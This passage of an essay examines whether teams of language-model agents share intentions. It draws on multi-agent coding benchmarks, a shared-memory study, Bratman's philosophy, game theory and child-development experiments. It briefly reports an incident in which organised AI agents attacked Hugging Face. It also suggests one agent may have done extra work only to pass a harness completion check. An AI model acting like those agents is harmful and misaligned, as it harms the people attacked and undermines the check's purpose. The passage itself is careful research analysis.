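| Pipeline | An architect, two programmers and a tester work one after another | 81.9 |
| Manager | A manager who writes no code plans, assigns and approves | 81.6 |
| Competition | Two separate teams each build everything, and the better version wins | 81.5 |
| Swarm | Agents claim tasks from a shared list | 79.3 |
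| Adversarial | One agent looks for defects and can block completion | 77.1 |
| Layer specialists | Two agents build the screens and two build the server behind them | 76.9 |
| Open-source review | A change goes in only when a reviewer approves it | 73.5 |

The averages are close, but scores for a single project varied much more. On a tool for tracking software requirements, teams scored 91.7 when they wrote tests first and 57.2 with open-source review. Teams scored higher writing tests first than with open-source review on nine of the ten projects, so that difference is probably real. Most of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since Ren and colleagues generally ran each combination of project, model and mode only once.

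The scores don't fully support their summary of the results. They write that heavy managerial oversight makes teams worse, but teams with a manager scored slightly above the overall average of 80.1 and did best on two projects. They also credit pipelines with the fastest progress and the highest quality, but the pipeline came fourth on average, and with DeepSeek v4 Pro it took longer than any other mode.

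The layer specialists did best on a system for managing users' permissions, where the screens and the server met at one clear interface. They did worst on a system for managing a company's equipment, where a single request had to change stored data, stay within each user's permissions and update the screen. No agent was responsible for the whole request, so agreeing on an interface was not enough to make the parts work together.

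### Reports every four minutes

All ten modes used the same underlying software. About every four minutes, it prompted each agent to report its finished work, test evidence, obstacles and next steps, then sent all of them a combined report. Agents could also message each other directly. The software ended a round only when every agent was idle and the required files existed, even if agents had already said they were finished.

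This software takes over part of an agent's duty to inform its partners. Jennings's agents had to recognise that their commitment had ended and tell their partners. Here an agent only has to answer a routine question, and the software passes the answer on. Everyone can also see the same report, which brings the agents' plans closer to being common knowledge.

One of these reports comes from four Claude Opus 4.8 agents building the messaging service as a feature squad. Agent 1 wrote that the other three had crashed because of a fault at the model provider, and that it had taken over the remaining work on the screens. The feature squad mode gave each agent its own part of the application, so Agent 1 was doing more than its share. The unhelpful duet singers would refuse to do this. But the round could not end without the required files, so Agent 1 may have been trying to pass that check rather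 than to support its teammates.

The same report shows Agents 2 and 3 still planning to work on screens. Agent 3 planned to coordinate with Agent 1 about where its work would fit, but Agent 2 mentioned no such plan. The report revealed a possible clash, which the agents had to resolve themselves. They seem to have done so, since the team scored 97 points, the highest on that project.

Every mode had the reports, so it is hard to say how much they helped. None of the ten modes used a single agent, so the study also cannot show whether any team did better than one agent would have. Ren and colleagues built the software, the benchmark and the grader themselves, though it is somewhat reassuring that the grader's scores closely matched teaching assistants' rankings of student projects (a correlation of 0.87).

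Missing features and incomplete logic made up 56 per cent of the failed checks, and faults in connecting the parts only 2.6 per cent. Yet Ren and colleagues think that teams are limited mainly by how well agents' work fits together. In 39 per cent of runs, one broken function, such as the login, prevented the grader from testing others that depended on it. They call this a failure specific to teams, since one agent's mistake can hide another's correct work, but a broken login would also block those tests in a program written by one agent.

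### Calendars and locks

Developers can combine several such devices in one harness. The table shows what some of them contribute to a shared plan and what they leave to the agents. A merge queue is a program that adds finished changes to the shared code one at a time and rejects any that fail its tests.

| Device | What it contributes | What it leaves to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common task description | The same J in every agent's context | Adopting J as an end |
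| Planner | Parts that are unlikely to clash | Reporting when the division doesn't work |
| Status reports | Evidence of one another's plans | Noticing clashes and revising |
| List of claimed tasks | A record of who is doing what | Making the finished parts fit |
| File lock | No simultaneous edits to the same file | Preserving a partner's work afterwards |
| Merge queue | No change that fails the tests | Repairing a rejected change without harming a partner's |

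People use outside aids too. A couple planning a wedding may keep most of the plan in a calendar and a caterer's contract rather than in their heads. They still share an intention to hold the wedding, because they consult the calendar and act on it. A language-model agent depends even more on written records, since it has only the text in its context. If its own notes can count as an intention when they guide what it does, it would be odd not to count notes in a file that its teammates also read. The rotating teams relied on such notes when one agent took over a role from another, and they did as well as any other teams.

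But a lock prevents collisions whatever the agents intend. Two agents willing to overwrite each other's code can't do so while the lock holds, and their edits may look just like those of two considerate agents. The wedding calendar, by contrast, helps only if the couple read it and care about keeping to it.

A device's relevance to shared intention therefore depends on whether it works through the agents' own planning. A status report does, because it has no effect unless an agent reads it and adjusts. A lock mostly doesn't. It prevents one kind of collision whether or not the agents intend to avoid it, so the lack of such collisions is no evidence that they had that intention. A list of claimed tasks is a kind of lock if the software blocks an agent from starting a task that another has claimed, but it is more like a calendar if the agents are free to ignore it and choose not to.

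The two competing teams did not have to make their plans mesh with each other's, because the software kept the better of their two programs instead of combining them. Only members of the same team had to make their work fit together. This mode still scored above average.

Agents that rely on a lock or a queue may still share an intention. Grosz and Hunsberger discuss Searle's example of business school graduates who believe that they will help humanity by each pursuing their own interests. In one version, each graduate does so without thinking of the others. In the other, they make a pact to help humanity in this way. The two groups may behave identically, but only the graduates who made the pact intend that they help humanity together. Similarly, agents might each keep to their own task and leave the queue to combine the results because they have agreed to build the program that way. The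 queue would work the same way if each agent had no goal beyond its own task.

Software can also imitate persistence interdependence. When a harness shuts down a run, all the agents' intentions end together, but none ends because another did. Agents that follow the rules of SharedPlans come closer to what Bratman describes, because each keeps its group intention until the group decides otherwise, and that decision depends on what the others submit. A programmer wrote this rule, and the agents may not understand why it is there. On the functional reading of intention, this does not disqualify them as long as the rule governs how they plan.

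## Coordination that does not come from shared intention

Suppose Ann and Ben intend to knock down an old shed together. They lean against it while they discuss how to begin, and it collapses. Their shared intention helped bring the shed down, since they would not have been leaning on it otherwise, but they brought it down by accident.

Bratman's connection condition excludes such cases by requiring the shared intention to lead to the joint activity J through mutual responsiveness, in which each agent adjusts its plans and actions to the other's for the sake of J. Bratman notes that two soldiers fighting to the death also respond closely to each other, but not in pursuit of anything they both intend.

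The condition also excludes what Bratman calls prepackaged cooperation. Gold and Sugden explain in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) that people cooperate in this way when they settle every role in advance, perhaps together, and then carry out their parts without interacting further or responding to each other. Two agents in CooperBench come close to this if they agree how to divide the files and then work in their separate copies without sending another message.

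Work that fits together may not satisfy Bratman's account, either because the agents have no shared intention or because their shared intention did not produce the fit. In agent teams, several other things could produce the fit. Someone may have assigned the agents parts that fit together. Each agent may be adjusting to what it expects the others to do, for its own ends. Agents may be using traces that others have left in a file or a database. Or the agents may be copies of one model that tend to produce similar outputs.

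### Parts assigned from above

Suppose a publisher sends the odd-numbered chapters of a novel to one translator and the even-numbered chapters to another, gives both the same list of spellings for the characters' names, and tells neither about the other. The translated chapters will fit together because the publisher planned them that way.

People can also work under an authority without caring about its goals. *Massively Shared Agency* calls such people alienated and argues that the modern world depends on joint projects that include them. It treats Bratman's theory as the most plausible available, but holds that any theory that excludes these projects must be supplemented or revised. On this view, people who take orders can still act together in some sense. But a good result is poor evidence that they share an intention of Bratman's kind, because alienated workers can produce it too.

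In agent teams, an orchestrator is the obvious source of assigned parts, but an experimenter's instructions can have a similar effect. In CooperBench, for example, agents had instructions to divide shared files. Assignment explains less of their coordination when agents decide something that nobody has decided for them, as the ParallACT pairs with a common end did when they chose who would own the disputed code.

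### The equilibrium objection

Agents can also fit their actions together because each does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do. If those expectations are correct, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. Bratman denies that this is enough for acting together, but Gold and Sugden argue that his own basic conditions fail to exclude such cases.

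The example is a game called Hawk-Dove, in which two people want the same valuable resource. Playing dove means offering to share it but backing down if the other tries to take everything. Playing hawk means demanding all of it and being ready to fight. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second plays dove | Second plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| First plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
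| First plays hawk | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose both players know that people in the first player's position almost always play hawk and people in the second player's position almost always play dove. If these two do the same, neither can gain by changing alone. The first player would get 2 instead of 3 by switching to dove, and the second would get −5 instead of 0 by switching to hawk.

The first player can intend this outcome and expect it to come about partly because the second player intends to play dove. The second player can have the matching intention and expectation, and all of this can be common knowledge. If they play many rounds, each player's plan for a single round can count as a subplan, and the subplans mesh because the players can carry out all of them. Gold and Sugden conclude that the players seem to satisfy Bratman's basic conditions, although one is simply taking the resource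 and the other is letting him.

### Expecting is not intending

Gold and Sugden foresaw that Bratman might object to one step in this argument. They treat intending that J come about through another person's intention as believing that the person has that intention and acting on the belief. Bratman replies that equating intending with believing is "quite simply, false". The player who backs down in Hawk-Dove expects the other to take everything, but he has no reason to look for ways to bring this about or to reject options that would prevent it. He would gladly take a share if the other player hesitated.

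Bratman grants that equilibrium with common knowledge comes close to persistence interdependence. But it does not guarantee that either person intends that they J, that their intentions interlock, that they intend their subplans to mesh, that they would help each other, or that they are mutually responsive in ways that track J. In one version of his Fifth Avenue example, the Stranger would prefer to push the other walker along but is too weak. He expects the other walker's own intention to keep him walking, and acts accordingly, but does not intend that this intention be effective.

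A further reply could draw on the readiness to help and the mutual responsiveness in action that Bratman required in 1992. Gold and Sugden accept that these conditions distinguish his view more clearly from equilibrium, but they object that he states them informally, so we have to rely on our prior grasp of cooperation to apply them.

Bratman's reply works well for Hawk-Dove, because one of the players would rather have a different outcome. It is less decisive when both players want the same outcome. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. Each may well intend that they both choose high, partly through the other's choice, and would help the other do so if necessary. Bratman could accept that such players share an intention, at least if they met his other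 conditions.

For Gold and Sugden, it depends on how the players reasoned. One player might think that the other is equally likely to choose either option. Choosing high is then worth 1 on average and choosing low is worth 0.5, so she chooses high as an individual. Another might ask what the two of them should do, see that it is best for both to choose high, and do her part. Gold and Sugden call this team reasoning, and they set it out in steps:

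1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that every member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with one objective.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the group to do as well as possible by that objective.
4. It is common knowledge that one particular combination of actions is best for the group.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

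They count an intention as collective only if the agent reached it by this kind of reasoning. The two Hi-Lo players both intend to choose high, so an observer who looked only at their intentions would miss the difference in reasoning.

Team reasoning also solves a puzzle about the game. Standard game theory can't show that rational players should choose high, because each player's best choice is whatever they expect the other to choose. Yet people find the game easy. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose high, both when it paid ten times as much as low and when it paid only slightly more. In *On collective intentions*, Bardsley similarly complains that philosophers sometimes reduce collective action to a set of actions that each serve an individual's ends, and so lose the point of view of a "we".

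Two coding agents with a common goal are in a position much like Hi-Lo, since both succeed if the combined program works. One agent might choose its part based on what its partner will probably do, while another might choose by working out how the pair should divide the work. They could still send the same messages and write the same code. Gold and Sugden see a use for Bratman's account, suggesting that it describes how people commit themselves to working as a group, while team reasoning explains how they then choose what each will do.

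### Is game theory with intentions enough?

Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* describes Bratman's approach as an extension of game theory. Game theory explains behaviour by beliefs, payoffs and strategies. Philosophers in Bratman's tradition add intentions, understood as parts of plans, and claim that this is enough to explain acting together without an irreducible group agent.

Asarnow agrees that this works for people who plan, but argues that creatures without lasting plans could act together too. He imagines a series of them, with beliefs and desires but no intentions about the future:

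- The simplest creatures have desires only about their own actions and outcomes. They can reach a Nash equilibrium but don't act together.
- More complex creatures also want the others to do their parts, which may lead them to help.
- Still more complex creatures have beliefs and desires about one another's desires. Each can want both to J partly through the other's desire to J, want to respond to the other, and want neither to do anything incompatible with what the other most wants.

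The desires of the most complex creatures match Bratman's conditions closely. Asarnow acknowledges that these creatures still could not plan a party together. But two people who meet by chance and walk together for a few streets act together without planning anything further. If their walk counts as shared agency, he argues, so does a similar walk by two of these creatures, provided they actually act on the relevant desires. He considers the objection that their cooperation would be precarious because desires, unlike intentions, need not be stable or consistent.

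If Asarnow is right, an AI agent that fails to keep its plans from one step to the next might still act together with a partner in a short exchange. His account could therefore cover agents that lose track of agreements, but not agents that pursue only their own rewards, because even the creatures he describes must most want both parties to perform the joint action. In the Stanford resource game, for example, strategic adjustment is enough to explain why agents talked, conceded and agreed.

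### Traces in a shared store

An agent that adjusts strategically needs some idea of what others will do, but an agent that responds to traces may not even know that others exist. Termites build nests partly by responding to the material that other termites have deposited, and biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. Software agents leave traces in files, caches and databases.

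In November 2026, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland published *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, which tested whether language-model agents would use each other's traces without being told about each other. An incident that July had prompted the study. A large group of AI agents had organised itself and taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

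In each run, called a world, four agents worked at the same time, all on the same model. Each agent had a short arithmetic task and a store where it could save values under names it chose. It had up to 20 steps, and at each step it could list the names in the store, read a value, write one, or submit its answer. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it could keep intermediate results. They did not mention other agents, and nothing in the store showed who had written an entry.

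Two of the four agents held halves of one calculation. In one world, agent 0 had to find C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and agent 2 had to find C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838. Each had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. The remaining agents had tasks that they could complete alone. The agents with the halves, running on GPT-6 Astra, proceeded as follows:

1. Both listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
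2. Agent 0 saved C_B as 34, and agent 2 saved C_A as 39.
3. Both listed the contents again and saw the new names.
4. Each read the value it lacked.
5. Both checked the list once more and submitted 1,326, the correct answer.

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original software or results. The two researchers then ran more worlds to find out what the agents' success depended on. They fixed the design of these runs in advance, and neither could see the other's results until both had recorded a digital fingerprint of their own results. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, with the original version first and the rebuilt version second. A joint success is a world in which both agents with halves gave the right answer.

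| Condition | Worlds in which an agent read another's entry | Joint successes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with a reminder to check again | 50 / 50 of 50 | 49 / 47 of 50 |
| Private stores, with the reminder | 0 / 0 of 50 | 0 / 0 of 50 |
| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 / 1 of 50 | 1 / 0 of 50 |

With private stores, each agent saw only its own entries, but its instructions were identical. The agents therefore had no other route to the right answer, yet they kept looking for one and used the store more often when it was private than when it was shared.

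### One sentence about checking again

The reminder in the agents' instructions was "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing it nearly eliminated the effect, because no agent with a half then looked at the store after its partner had saved something. The logs show that every such agent looked at the start, when the store was empty, and that its partner typically saved a value one step later. With the reminder, 99 of 100 agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one looked again after their partner had saved something, and all of them read it. Removing the reminder also reduced the number of worlds in which at least one agent saved its half, from all 50 to 28 in the original version and 23 in the rebuilt one.

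An agent that expected a partner to supply the missing half would have had good reason to look again without being told. These agents did not look again, which suggests that they were following an instruction about their own workspace rather than waiting for a partner.

Other models differed mainly in whether their agents saved anything for a partner to find. Claude Sonnet 5's agents rarely saved their halves. With a shared store and the reminder, they had 0 joint successes in 50 worlds in one version and 1 in 50 in the other. But both Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash could use a partner's result when it was there. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 and 50 worlds, and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 in both versions, although none of Gemini's agents with a half had saved anything in 100 worlds of the original main study.

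The effect of the reminder is less certain for other models. When the researchers removed it from the original version, the number of worlds in which a GPT-5.4 mini agent read another's entry fell from 33 to 11 of 50. The rebuilt version showed no clear effect (6 of 29 worlds versus 6 of 39), but it had lost many worlds because the software rejected the format of the model's replies. The wording of the instructions also matters. In an earlier round, the second researcher wrote new instructions telling each agent that the other value was not given. With these instructions, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in 41 of 50 worlds but had only 13 joint successes.

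### Complementary results without a known partner

Each GPT-6 Astra agent supplied exactly what the other lacked, and both reached the right answer. But no prompt mentioned a partner whose intention the agent could count on. This makes the study the clearest case so far of complementary results without evidence of interlocking intentions. In most of the other experiments, the agents knew they had partners. The unaware pairs in ParallACT did not, but neither agent in those pairs used the other's work.

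The study also fails the common-end check. Both agents were looking for the same number, but each received it as the answer to its own task. The agents therefore had no chance to adopt a common end, and the results don't show that these models can't share an intention.

An agent might still have guessed that it had a partner, since its task mentioned a value that it could not compute. To find out, Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the reasoning recorded in the main study's original version. Of the 381 agents that held a half and read another agent's entry, 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, or someone they could ask. Fourteen of these were among Claude Haiku 4.5's 80 agents, one of which expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 agents mentioned anyone. Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing another agent's entry, so they were probably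 guessing from the task. The recorded reasoning may be incomplete, but even the agents that guessed correctly had only supposed that somebody else existed, which is much less than intending to do something with them.

### Using a result and writing to be read

Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish three claims: that an agent read another's output, that the output changed what the agent did, and that the other agent wrote it in order to be read. The logs establish the first, and the comparison with private stores establishes the second. Neither settles the third, which would require a design that varies what the writer can know about its readers.

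The researchers do think one result is evidence against an intention to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves in all 50 worlds whether the store was shared or private, as someone keeping private notes would. But the researchers also point out that the agents could not tell which kind of store they had. An agent that hoped somebody would read its entry would have written just as often to a private store. So we should expect equal rates from note-taking, but they are not evidence against an intention to communicate.

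Traces can also be part of a shared activity. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the agents that swapped roles knew they would have successors and left notes for them. Such traces have an intended reader. The Tampere agents lacked any evidence of an intended reader.

### Copies that choose the same name

Copies of a model can seem to coordinate just because they do the same thing. In the Tampere world described above, the two agents with self-contained tasks each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". The second answer replaced the first, so when agent 1 looked up its own answer, 52, it found 77. It noted that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52. The study's measure counted this accidental collision as one agent reading another's entry.

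Under the second researcher's new instructions, GPT-5 nano's agents read each other's entries in 17 of 50 worlds but never had a joint success. Of the 76 reads, 61 were name collisions, in which an agent looked up a name it had already used, often a generic one such as "calc" or "temp", and found that another agent had since replaced the value. When Abrahamsson and colleagues excluded such reads, the count fell from 17 worlds to 2.

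Similar habits could also help, because two copies that choose the same name for the same thing can find each other's entries. But in the successful worlds, names such as C_A and C_B came from the tasks, and the study did not mix models, so it is unclear how much the agents' similarity contributed. Copies cannot always rely on their similarity, as the failures with identical partners in the animal game showed.

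### Which explanations remain

For each main result, the table lists the rival explanations that could still account for it without a shared intention, and those that the experiment's design makes less likely.

| Result | Rival explanation that remains | Rival explanation that is less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro agents sent information for no reward | Copies with the same habit of answering, or strategic sending to keep replies coming | Assignment of the particular exchanges, since agents chose what to request and send |
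| Some CooperBench pairs confirmed a division of work | Assignment, since the instructions told them to divide files | Traces, since neither could see the other's edits |
| ParallACT agents succeeded by taking turns | Traces, in the form of the first agent's code | Similar outputs, since the second agent had to add something different |
| ParallACT subagents succeeded under an orchestrator | Assignment | None clearly, since the orchestrator could also run them one after the other |
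| ParallACT pairs with a common end agreed on an owner | Strategic adjustment to a partner with the same goal | Similar outputs, since one agent had to leave the code to the other |
| Stanford pairs agreed on how to share resources | Strategic adjustment for private reward | Traces, since neither could see the other's order |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in ALEM acted at the same moment | Strategic adjustment, since each earned its own bonus | Traces alone, since removing messages greatly reduced coordination |
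| GPT-6 Astra agents in the Tampere study completed each other's calculations | Traces, together with halves that the experimenter had made to fit | Strategic adjustment, since no prompt disclosed a partner |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents may have sent information because they wanted the group to succeed, but the design does not rule out reciprocity as the reason. The agents met over 20 rounds, so they had time to benefit from one another's goodwill.

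The ParallACT pairs with a common end are the hardest to explain without shared intention. The main remaining alternative explanation is individual reasoning like that of a Hi-Lo player, who works out her best choice from what the other player will probably do. Bratman could still count such a pair as sharing an intention if each agent really intended the joint result and was disposed to support the other's part in it. Gold and Sugden would also ask whether each agent had reasoned about what it should do or about what the two of them should do.

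## Experiments that could decide the question

An agent that cares only about its own part of a job often behaves like one that cares about the whole job, because most problems that spoil the job also spoil the agent's part. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs a problem that harms the whole job but not the agent's part. A change in a partner's plan during the work can create one.

### Changing a partner's plan

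Suppose agents A and B are building the checkout for an online shop. A writes the code that calculates what a customer owes, and B writes the code that prints the invoice. A also has its own job, writing a report on last month's discounts, which the checkout does not need. Both agents have instructions to deliver a working checkout, the joint activity J. Halfway through, B announces one of four changes.

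| | J unaffected | J affected |
|---|---|---|
| A's own task unaffected | B renames a variable that only B's code uses | B's invoice will expect amounts in cents, while A's code returns euros |
| A's own task affected | B will delete the discount file, which only A's report needs | B will store prices as text, which makes A's calculation crash |

If B switches to cents, A's code still passes its own tests, but the invoice will show 20 cents for an order that costs €20. An agent committed only to its own task has no reason to fix this, whereas an agent committed to J does and can convert the amounts or ask B to do so.

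A script should play B, so that every agent tested as A has the same partner. The harness should put the announcement directly into A's context, because an agent can't respond to a message it never opens. The problems should take about equal work to fix, and the announcements should not mention the problems' consequences. A counts as revising if, before it finishes, it changes its plan or code to deal with the announcement or offers B a solution.

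A might also do nothing because it doesn't see the problem. To check, the experimenter can run several copies of A from its context just after the announcement and ask each one whether the checkout will still work. If most copies see the problem and A still ignores it, lack of understanding is an unlikely explanation.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often A might revise in 100 runs of each kind, with and without a common end.

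| What B's change affects | With a common end | Without a common end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 5% |
| A's own task only | 84% | 85% |
| J only | 58% | 17% |
| Both | 92% | 87% |

The main measure is how much more often A revises when only J is at stake than when nothing is. With a common end, this is 58 − 6 = 52 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) ≈ 0.11

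or about 11 points. With 20 runs of each kind it would be about 24 points.

When B's change also affects A's own task, harm to J adds only 8 points (92 − 84), because A would nearly always revise anyway. Averaging the two effects gives 30 points, which understates A's concern for J. The experimenter should therefore choose the first comparison as the main one before running the experiment.

In the runs without a common end, A receives the same description of B's work and the same announcements, but nobody asks it to make the checkout work. The effect of J falls to 17 − 5 = 12 points. The common end accounts for 52 − 12 = 40 points, with a margin of about 14 points. ParallACT could not isolate the common end in this way because other things changed along with it.

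The remaining 12 points could come from a habit of repairing any fault the agent notices. If that habit explained everything, A would revise about as often without the common end as with it. An agent that reacts to every announcement would also revise when B merely renames a variable. Removing the common end should hardly change the effect of A's own task, which is 78 points with the common end and 80 without. If that effect also fell sharply, A might be paying less attention to B's messages.

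Even a large effect of J would not show that A's intention interlocks with B's. A might fix the checkout by rewriting B's invoice code without asking. If A did this in 40 of the 58 revisions, it would resemble the kidnapper who wants both people to reach New York. The experimenter should count separately the runs in which A adapts its own code, proposes a solution or overwrites B's code. The script playing B has no intentions, so these runs can show only A's side of a shared intention. To show that two real models share an intention, each would have to pass the test in A's role.

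### Messages that inform and messages that change something

The announcement has to change what A does, but a log can appear to show that effect when there was none. Suppose Ann and Ben both hear that it will rain. Ann texts Ben that she won't paint today, and Ben stays at home. Her message described her plan accurately, but he would have stayed at home without it because of the forecast.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Positive signalling means that a message is statistically related to what its sender observes or does, and positive listening means that the message changes the receiver's beliefs or behaviour. They trained pairs of small neural networks by trial and error to play simple games. In each round, both agents saw a new set of possible payoffs for both players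 and exchanged messages before acting.

One measure of signalling is how much a message m reveals about its sender's next action a:

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and it is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. In the smallest games it averaged 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before it was received. The measure was still 0.198, although no agent could have been using the other's messages.

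The signals were a by-product of the agents' design. One network produced both the action and the message, so the features that determined one also shaped the other. When each had its own network, the measure fell to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues also changed the message an agent received while holding the rest of the game fixed. This had practically no effect on the agent's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

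Testing for positive listening therefore calls for an intervention in which the experimenter changes only the message. Counting which messages precede which actions can also miss listening that did occur. Suppose A's code returns euros in half the runs and cents in the other half, and B announces one or the other at random. If A always adapts, it will revise its code whenever B announces the other unit, which will happen in half the runs after either announcement. A's revisions will then seem unrelated to what B said, although A listened every time.

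Language-model agents make such interventions easy. The experimenter can save A's context just before the announcement and make two copies, then tell one that B will use cents and the other that B will keep to euros. Models can respond differently to identical text, so each copy has to run many times. The alternative message should be as plausible as the real one, because Lowe and colleagues warn that networks may fail when their messages are suddenly blanked out, even if those messages were useless.

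Listening falls far short of responsiveness for the sake of J. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls listening "a relatively weak demand". An agent that hears about the cents and responds by deleting the invoice has listened, but it has not responded for the sake of J.

### Interrupting a partner

Psychologists have long used scripted partners with children too young to explain what they intend. In a study from 2006, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months with an adult partner. Each of the four tasks needed two people:

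- Elevator: one person pushed up a cylinder and held it while the other took out a toy.
- Tube with handles: both pulled at once to open a long tube with a toy inside.
- Double tube: one person sent a block down one of two tubes and the other caught it in a can.
- Trampoline: both held the rim and made a block bounce.

Once a child was taking part successfully, the adult stopped for 15 seconds in each of two further trials, looking at the child but not responding. Warneken and colleagues reasoned that a child with a shared goal would try to bring him back. They also gave three young human-raised chimpanzees slightly modified versions of the tasks, with a familiar caretaker as the partner and food as the reward. The table shows what the children and chimpanzees did for most of each interruption. The children's figures are averages, and the chimpanzees' are counts.

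| Main behaviour | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to re-engage the partner | 22% | 38% | 0 of 22 |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% | 3 of 22 |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29% | 22% | 11 of 22 |
| Left or played at something else | 23% | 17% | 8 of 22 |

Every child communicated with the adult about the task at least once, for instance by pointing at the elevator or pushing a handle towards him. No chimpanzee did so, though Warneken and colleagues could not reliably code where the chimpanzees looked. Thirty of the 32 children also tried to put a toy back after getting it out, apparently to play again. The chimpanzees cooperated for food but had no interest in the trampoline.

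Warneken and colleagues say that children seldom tried to complete the task another way without their partner. Yet solo attempts dominated more than a fifth of the interruptions at both ages, and at 18 months they were at least as common as attempts to re-engage the adult. The children clearly understood that the adult had a role, but many did not always insist that he play it. Three chimpanzees are also far too few to represent a species.

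Later research on apes has made the contrast less sharp. *Don't interrupt* (2020), a news report, describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted bonobos grooming each other, with a loud noise or by calling one of them by name. A few minutes later, the bonobos resumed with the same partner. In *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes’ natural joint actions* (2021), Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues found that bonobos and chimpanzees often did the same after natural interruptions, even returning to the same part of the body or the same kind of play. An ape might do this because it enjoys grooming and its partner is still nearby, so resuming is weaker evidence than trying to bring back a reluctant partner. The data on games with an object, like those of 2006, are still inconsistent, according to *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts* (2025), a study of 23 apes.

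### A partner or a tool?

A child who tries to bring back the adult may just need somebody to hold up the elevator. Warneken and colleagues raised this "social tool" interpretation themselves. *Collaborative partner or social tool* (Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello, 2012) tested it by crossing two factors, much as the plan-change experiment does. The child needed the adult in two of the games but could easily play the other two alone, such as letting toy trains roll down parallel ramps. The adult stopped either because she couldn't continue (she knocked her train over and said "Oh, whoops!") or because she didn't want to (she put it aside and said "Well, no").

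A child who sees the adult as a tool should encourage her mainly when the game needs two people. The table shows how often children encouraged her, by word or gesture.

| | 27 months | 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adult unable to continue | 39% | 33% |
| Adult unwilling to continue | 26% | 19% |
| Child needed the adult | 34% | 27% |
| Child did not need the adult | 31% | 27% |

Whether the children needed the adult made no significant difference, but her reason for stopping did. This counts against the tool interpretation and suggests that the children were responding to her intention, since an adult who has dropped her train presumably still wants to play, while one who has put it aside does not. The evidence is only moderately strong, because each age group had 24 children and the difference between unable and unwilling adults only just reached significance.

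The same paper reports other research in which children of about this age tend to encourage a partner even if the two never agreed to play together, and help another child equally often whether the task is joint or individual. They might therefore fail the comparison between cases with and without a common end. By the age of three, children distinguish these cases better. After agreeing to play, they expect the partner to keep to the agreement, and they feel a need to acknowledge that they are leaving when they do.

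### Do Bratman's conditions ask too much?

To intend that we J by way of your intention and subplans that mesh, I must be able to think about your intentions. Pacherie (2011), in *Framing Joint Action*, objects that this requires too much sophistication, since young children act together before they can do it. The lecture notes *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention* cite a 2016 study that supports her. In it, three- and five-year-olds planned ahead when they used an apparatus alone but did not take a partner's actions into account. Seven-year-olds took them into account with practice, and adults did so from the start. The toddlers who pointed at the elevator may therefore have been acting jointly without being able to mesh their plans with anyone's.

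In *Joint Action and Development*, Butterfill (2012) argues that an objection to Bratman based on children's ages alone is weak, because psychologists disagree about when children begin to understand intentions. His own objection starts from the view, held by several psychologists, that children learn to understand minds partly by acting with others. If so, their earliest joint actions can't already require much of that understanding. Butterfill doesn't conclude that Bratman is wrong, since there may be more than one kind of joint action, and the simpler kind may involve shared goals rather than shared intentions.

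Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, so toddlers who act together without meeting them do not seem to be counterexamples. Their behavior does show that passing an interruption test is not enough to establish a shared intention of Bratman's kind.

Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, proposes a lighter account that she thinks does apply to young children. On this account, two people share an intention to do something if:

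- each thinks of herself as a member of a team made up of the two of them;
- each believes that the other does too;
- each reasons that this is the best thing for the team to do;
- each therefore intends to do her part.

Like Gold and Sugden, Pacherie relies on team reasoning, but she also explains how it begins. She follows the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that people come to think as "we" because of how a situation strikes them, not because they choose to. This is more likely when their common interests and dependence on each other stand out.

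The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference team reasoning can make. Each of two players gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but the pair does best if both cooperate. Pacherie cites research in which 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperated, even though they played only once and anonymously. An experimenter could give AI agents a disguised version of the game with the same payoffs, described either as a team's results or as two individuals' results. More cooperation under the team description would fit Pacherie's account, but the agents might just be following a cue in the wording.

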